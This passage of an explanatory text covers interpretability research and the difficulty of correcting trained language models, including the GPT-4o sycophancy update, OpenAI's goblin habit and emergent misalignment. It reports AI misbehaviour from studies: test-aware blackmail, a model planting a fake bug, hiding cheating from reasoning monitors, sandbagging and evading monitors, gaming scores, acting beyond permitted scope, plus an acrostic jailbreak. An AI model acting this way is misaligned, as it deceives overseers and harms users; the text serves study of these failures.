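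Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by reversing the activity of particular features. When they reversed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which was still about the right size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments confirm that the two paths are separate but also show that the account cannot predict every answer.

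Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its answer contained the same features as before. Haiku learned to produce such explanations because its training text is full of people explaining sums in the schoolbook way. Its ability to add developed separately, through whatever changes to the weights made its answers more accurate.

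The method that the model described takes only a few lines to write by hand:

```python
def add(columns):            # pairs of digits, from right to left
    digits, carry = [], 0
    for a, b in columns:
        total = a + b + carry
        digits.append(total % 10)
        carry = total // 10
    return digits + [carry]
```

To add 36 and 59, the program adds the ones to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds the tens and the carry to get 9. A reader can see that the carry is never more than 1, because the largest possible column sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, and that the same steps work for numbers of any length. A reader can't tell from the graph for 36 + 59 whether the same method applies to twelve-digit numbers. Someone would have to trace those additions separately, and might find a different method.

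The two adders also differ in how a person finds where else they are used. A programmer can search the source code for every call to `add`. Lindsey and colleagues had to look through texts that activated the "6 plus 9" feature, and found it active in astronomical tables, cost columns and lists of academic references. In one reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, the model added 36 to 1959 to predict the year, 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

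### What an explanation helps to predict

A good explanation should also predict behaviour that researchers have not yet tested. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for declining to answer are active by default in Haiku's chats, and that features for familiar names suppress them. This suggests that the model is most likely to make things up about people whose names it recognises but whom it knows little about. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named the AlexNet paper, which he did not write. The features for a familiar name were weakly active, and suppressing them made the model decline to answer.

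The researchers tested another prediction with a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words. Haiku began to comply and refused only when it started a new sentence. The graph suggested that the sentence break had helped trigger the refusal, so the researchers asked the model to use no punctuation, and the trick became somewhat more effective.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a quicker way to read a model's intermediate steps. Backpropagation calculates how a change in each weight would affect the loss. Gurnee and colleagues instead calculated how a change in the activity at each layer would affect what the model goes on to write, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

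$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the activity at the last layer, from which the model picks its next token. Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ gives a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

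They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping in another concept of the same kind. The answer changed to the right one for the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a related test, they used the same swap in several questions about a country, month, animal or number, and it worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the readings, so researchers can tell to some extent when to distrust them.

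The readings predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The representations the method finds account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. According to Anthropic, most of what a model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, does not depend on them.

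Still, this small part can contain information testers need. In one well-known blackmail test, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's readings before it had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 after researchers removed these representations. Its original behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, as the readings had correctly indicated. In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a fault in some code and decided to plant a false one. The word "fake" appeared in the readings before its text mentioned deception.

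Anthropic ran all these experiments on its own models. The basic method also works elsewhere, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even the published graphs covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

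Some of the gap comes from errors in the copy. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a copy of a small 18-layer model on prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence, the copy chose the same next token half the time. For Haiku, the average error in reproducing the feed-forward layers was 21.7%. The researchers add this error back as unexplained terms so that the totals match. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly everything for the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

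The method also does not explain how the model determines where to attend. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku chose B because features marked B as the correct option. The graph did not show the more interesting step, how Haiku matched 1945 to the question.

Explanations also take a lot of work. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and people have to label the features and group similar ones by hand. They make mistakes even in arithmetic, where labels are easy to check. The team first thought the "6 plus 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5. But it responds to 36 + 59 and not to 37 + 58, though both sums end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues expect such errors to be worse for features related to refusals, whose meanings are much harder to determine.

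A copy that matches the model on ordinary text may also work differently on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team built detectors for harmful requests and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of request. Detectors that used readable features did worse than simple ones that used the model's raw activity. So a decomposition can help people understand a network and still be a poor basis for a safety check.

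### Written reasoning

Reading the steps a reasoning model writes out takes much less work than tracing features. This text is better evidence than Haiku's account of carrying the 1, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest verbalizable representations in Sonnet 4.5 while it solved school mathematics problems. Its scores fell much less when it wrote out the steps, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

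But the working can still be false. Lindsey and colleagues compared two calculations by Haiku. To find the square root of 0.64, it really did use the square root of 64. It could not work out the cosine of 23,423 (about 0.755), but it wrote down a value anyway. In one version of the problem, the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 as the final answer. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku changed its working to reach them, whereas in the square-root problem it always found the correct root.

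Changing a hint and watching the answer is also an easy test to run, because it requires no access to the network's activity. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used it more widely in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

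A model's written reasoning can expose misconduct even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. The team then tried penalising the second model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researchers also co-wrote a paper that year that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

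OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, supported that warning. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning contained. Forkast reports scores for this control of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

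These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when instructed more than what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But a monitor is most useful against a model trying to avoid it, and OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning.

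Astra's reasoning may be less readable partly because of its architecture. The model uses looped transformers, which pass a token through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before any of it appears as text. Forkast blames this design. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more worried that other companies might follow and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

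### "Grown, not built"

People in the field often say that language models are grown, not built. Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* says that people do not program these models directly, and that the strategies the models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". The addition study gives an example. Nobody at Anthropic decided that Haiku should estimate a sum and look up its last digit, and the company had to run experiments to discover that it does. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology, where a simple process, evolution, has also produced very complicated mechanisms.

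The phrase fits less well with the decisions that developers make before and during training, which can have specific effects inside the network. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, then trained it further to exploit some of those biases. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases in this model and tested it on 100 short questions. It was active on all 100 when the questions were part of a chat, but on only one when they appeared as plain text. The model learned the feature from documents and rewards that Marks and colleagues had chosen.

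Commercial developers make similar choices with less visible results. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the mix of text in pretraining to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the later stages of training, and found that the readings contained reactions such as concern for safety, while the model was still processing a user's message, only after those stages. "Grown" describes how the mechanism forms, but the word can make these results sound accidental.

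A model's readability also depends partly on its developers. They can choose an architecture that does more of its work in text and avoid training the model to hide what it writes there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring. Fortune reports that he argued other companies might go further with less readable designs even if OpenAI did not.

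## Changing what a learned system does

The shop that charges £5 to deliver parcels of up to 20 kg can raise the limit to 25 kg by changing one number in its program. The programmer knows before running the new version that parcels between 20 and 25 kg will cost £5 instead of £15 and that every other charge will stay the same. Developers who want to stop a chatbot from flattering its users have no such number to change. They can change the training data, the reward signal, the prompt, the weights, the network's activity while it runs, or the ordinary code around it. Most of these changes are much less precise than the programmer's edit, and they can alter behaviour that was fine before.

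### Why a correction spreads

A network uses the same weights for many inputs, so correcting its answer to one input also changes its answers to others. For a single unit whose output is a weighted sum, this effect is easy to calculate. A training update adds a multiple of the input $x$ to the weights. If that changes the output for $x$ by $\Delta$, it changes the output for another input $x'$ by

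$$\Delta' = \Delta \times \frac{x \cdot x'}{x \cdot x}$$

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. Suppose a network represents rabbits as (1, 0) and income tax as (−0.5, 0.87). Training that raises a later unit's output for rabbits by 1 will lower it for income tax by 0.5, although no training example mentioned tax. In a deep network the calculation is more complicated, but the effect still depends on how similarly the network processes the two inputs, and nobody chooses that directly.

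Engineers at Google had met this problem in much simpler systems, such as those that rank products and advertisements. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues called it the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything." The principle applies to the inputs, the selection of data and the settings of the training program.

Correcting a faulty input can make a learned model less accurate. Suppose a model estimates the temperature from two thermometers, one of which reads 2 degrees too low. The model learns to average the readings and add 1. If someone then repairs the faulty thermometer, the estimate will be 1 degree too high until someone retrains the model. Sculley and colleagues recommended keeping a frozen copy of such an input until engineers had checked the new version. They also warned of feedback loops between separate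 systems. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving the first changes what users click on, and therefore the data the second learns from.

Most of the changes are too small to notice, so "everything" is an exaggeration in practice, but nobody can list the important ones in advance.

Conventional software has side effects too, and they can be expensive. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system. But a programmer who wants to change a shared function can first get a list of everything that calls it, while no tool can produce such a list for a change to a network's weights.

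### How a reward for nerdiness produced goblins

Changing the reward signal is a powerful way to change a model, but training favours whatever raises the score, whether or not the developers intended it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat in a racing game that scored more by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that took months to trace, unlike the boat's, which was obvious to anyone watching. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases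 did not look especially alarming at the time.

With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of these, "Nerdy", included instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

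The prompt explained part of the difference. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so the team suspected that training was amplifying it. They used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

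That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. The team tracked mentions in both conditions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in each. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one condition to the other. The parallel rise is good evidence for this but not conclusive, since something else could have raised both rates. Two training runs that differed only in the Nerdy reward would be a better test. The company's account also does not explain why the reward favoured creatures over other kinds of playfulness.

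The habit then spread through training data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. Some of the rewarded answers that mentioned goblins became training examples, and the next model mentioned goblins more readily. The team found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs also appeared, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

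### The repairs, and an instruction about pigeons

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of the training data. These last two changes addressed the cause, but they could help only models that had not yet been trained.

GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex. Since the habit was already in the weights, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it told the model never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to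 the request. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

A prompt is the quickest thing to change, because developers can write an instruction in a minute, try it, and delete it if it does harm, without any training. The goblin instruction in Codex applied too broadly. It covered every animal, although the team's search had shown that words like "frog" were usually harmless. It also left the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for users who wanted the model to mention the creatures again.

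### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

A year earlier, OpenAI had made a more serious mistake with rewards. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

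The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the button-based reward made this worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

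A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = (1-\lambda)M + \lambda F$$

where $M$ is the main score, $F$ is the score from user feedback, and $\lambda$ is the share given to feedback. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented.

| Share given to feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
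|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.74 | 0.645 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Suppose two teams each propose a change that moves 15% of the total weight to feedback. When each change is tested alone, the honest answer still scores well above the flattering one, but the two changes together make training favour flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, including tests of behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that get a thumbs-up, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers were good for the user.

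Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with its figures over their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence was qualitative.

Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. Restoring old weights is the only exact repair for a learned system because it brings back the earlier model and its known behaviour, but it also discards everything the update had improved.

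Willison (2025) compared the company's account to a good post-mortem of an outage, except that the fault was in a model's personality. Engineers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular line or setting, but the company listed several changes that "may have played a part". It had first said simply that it focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

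Some researchers worry about a more general fault, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning learns to pursue whatever its grader likes instead of the task. In 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for this that uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader prefers and what others, such as users, prefer, and then checks whose preferences the model follows. They repeat this at different points in reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear when the test was tried on the open model Olmo 3, so this kind of training does not always produce it.

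### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Developers often fine-tune a model to teach it a particular skill, and expect little else to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an exception. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw, and then asked the model about other things. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), its responses included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and arguing for wiping out humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

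People usually quote a figure of 20% for the share of answers that were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure came from eight questions the team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate and still remarkable for a model whose new training examples contained only code.

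According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in the controls, where models were fine-tuned on secure code or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause it. It seems to matter that the model learned to give insecure code to people who had not asked for it.

Later experiments produced the effect in many other settings. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of bad advice caused misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. The results were much the same for a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers also caused misalignment.

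Insecure code has a less reliable effect on other models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became consistently more misaligned after the insecure version. All 12 did worse on the same test when trained on reckless medical advice instead, partly because the test covers harm and safety, which are close to the subject of that advice.

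Domingues and colleagues removed test questions on the same subject as the training data, so that such overlap would not be mistaken for a real spread of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same requests with good answers, and the controls showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently. Wang and colleagues had also noticed such differences, with models trained on insecure code more likely to talk about wanting control and those trained on bad advice more likely to give users harmful advice.

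### A persona or a matter of distance

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the many kinds of characters a model learns to imitate during pretraining, including malicious ones. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers, strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to make those answers more likely, but it also makes the character's other behavior more likely. The team found a feature in GPT-4o that was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose in every misaligned model they examined. Some reasoning models wrote about having a "bad boy" persona before they answered.

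Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the effect is ordinary generalisation. Before fine-tuning, they recorded how a model represented the training examples and 822 test questions. After fine-tuning, the questions whose representations had been closest to the training data got the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. The formula for a single unit would suggest this, since there too a correction spreads most to similar inputs. However, the researchers compared averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, so distance would predict the answer to any one question less well.

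The form of the data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as program code, or insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average, although the content was the same. Prompting a model to act as an evil character produced harm that did not depend on distance, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on such a character.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every model contains the same "evil" setting. A weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens different characters to different degrees in different contexts, fits them better. The two teams also studied different models with different methods. Domingues and colleagues say the cause is still contested, because each explanation is based on a different combination of data, models and training, and nobody has tested them all on the same one.

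### Preventing and undoing the damage

Developers can reduce the effect without knowing its cause, most simply by cleaning the training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code. The feature for toxic characters was already more active at 5% bad examples, when the ordinary test still detected no misalignment, so monitoring that feature could give an early warning.

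Stopping training sooner also helps. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in seven of their training runs on insecure code. In five, they could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. They could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the trained skill, which was writing insecure code. Early stopping failed for medical advice, where misalignment appeared too soon to separate it from the task.

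More fine-tuning can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and gave it 35 more updates of four examples each. Retraining on secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did.

A remedy can also hide the problem. *Inoculation prompting* adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model learns to behave badly only when asked. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it cut misalignment in one model from about 20% to 3%, but that suitable prompts could bring much of it back. Domingues and colleagues describe other treated models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved when something in the prompt resembled their training data.

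### Editing activity and weights

Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a pattern of activity while a model runs, as in the experiment that changed Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". One way is to add a multiple of the pattern:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here $h$ is the activity at one layer, $d$ is the pattern, and $\alpha$ is a strength the researchers choose. Wang and colleagues used the feature for toxic characters this way. A positive $\alpha$ made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and a negative one suppressed them in the misaligned models. The weights stay the same, so the change is easy to undo.

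Pushing too hard makes the model incoherent, and the team had to stop when 10% of its answers no longer made sense. A pattern found in one model may also fail in another. Li and colleagues found a pattern for misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a copy trained on bad medical advice made that copy more misaligned. Removing the pattern found in the medical model itself worked as intended.

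Editing the weights comes closest to changing a line of code. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues, introduced a well-known method for doing this. It treats one layer as a store of facts, in which a pattern that stands for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, retrieves a pattern that stands for facts about it. The method calculates a small change to the layer's weights that makes the Eiffel Tower retrieve "Rome" instead of "Paris" and disturbs other subjects as little as possible. It still disturbs them somewhat because different subjects share the same weights, which is also why training on rabbits affected income tax.

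A bigger weakness is that the edit may not update other facts that should change with it. For example, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested implications of this kind in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that editing methods often failed to update them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. By contrast, in a database that stores each city's country once, changing the tower's city also changes its country.

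### Ten faults repaired automatically

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the best evidence that developers can often control what they train, despite these side effects. The study covered ten common faults, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts, leaks of private information and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to reduce it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

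The scoring was designed to reward a real change in behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. Results of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.5, while 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have a geometric mean of zero, although the ordinary average is the same. An agent therefore gained nothing by doing well on two benchmarks and ignoring the third. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

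For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the fault in nearly all of the longer, simulated conversations. The improvement did not carry over in this way when the agents worked towards only one benchmark.

A mitigated behaviour may still be present. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. The agents did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

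Repairing one fault can make another worse. The researchers cite work on consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way when only the framing of a question changes. This can entrench bad tendencies the model already has. In a further experiment, they therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method scored 65% on a simulated audit using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. But Claude Sonnet 5 had been working towards that same audit, so the score probably overstates how well the method works.

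Monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and may have missed other cases. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In a few, it tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

The study's main limit is that all these faults already had benchmarks. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and nobody was counting mentions of goblins before GPT-5.1, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve. The study also did not check whether the repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how the goblin mentions spread.

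### Code around the model

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and restrict its outputs. A filter that deletes any sentence containing "goblin" takes one line of code and applies every time. But it would also remove relevant sentences from an answer about folklore and miss "g0blin", much as hand-written spam rules did. A learned filter handles unusual spellings better, but it has the weaknesses of any other learned system.

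Permissions are more dependable because they apply to actions, not wording. In tests during 2026, agents acted outside their permitted scope, so limits in the surrounding code matter, but these can fail too. For example, a limit of £100 per payment does not prevent fifty payments of £99. A programmer can fix this by adding a daily limit in a few lines of code and testing it with payments just below and just above that limit.
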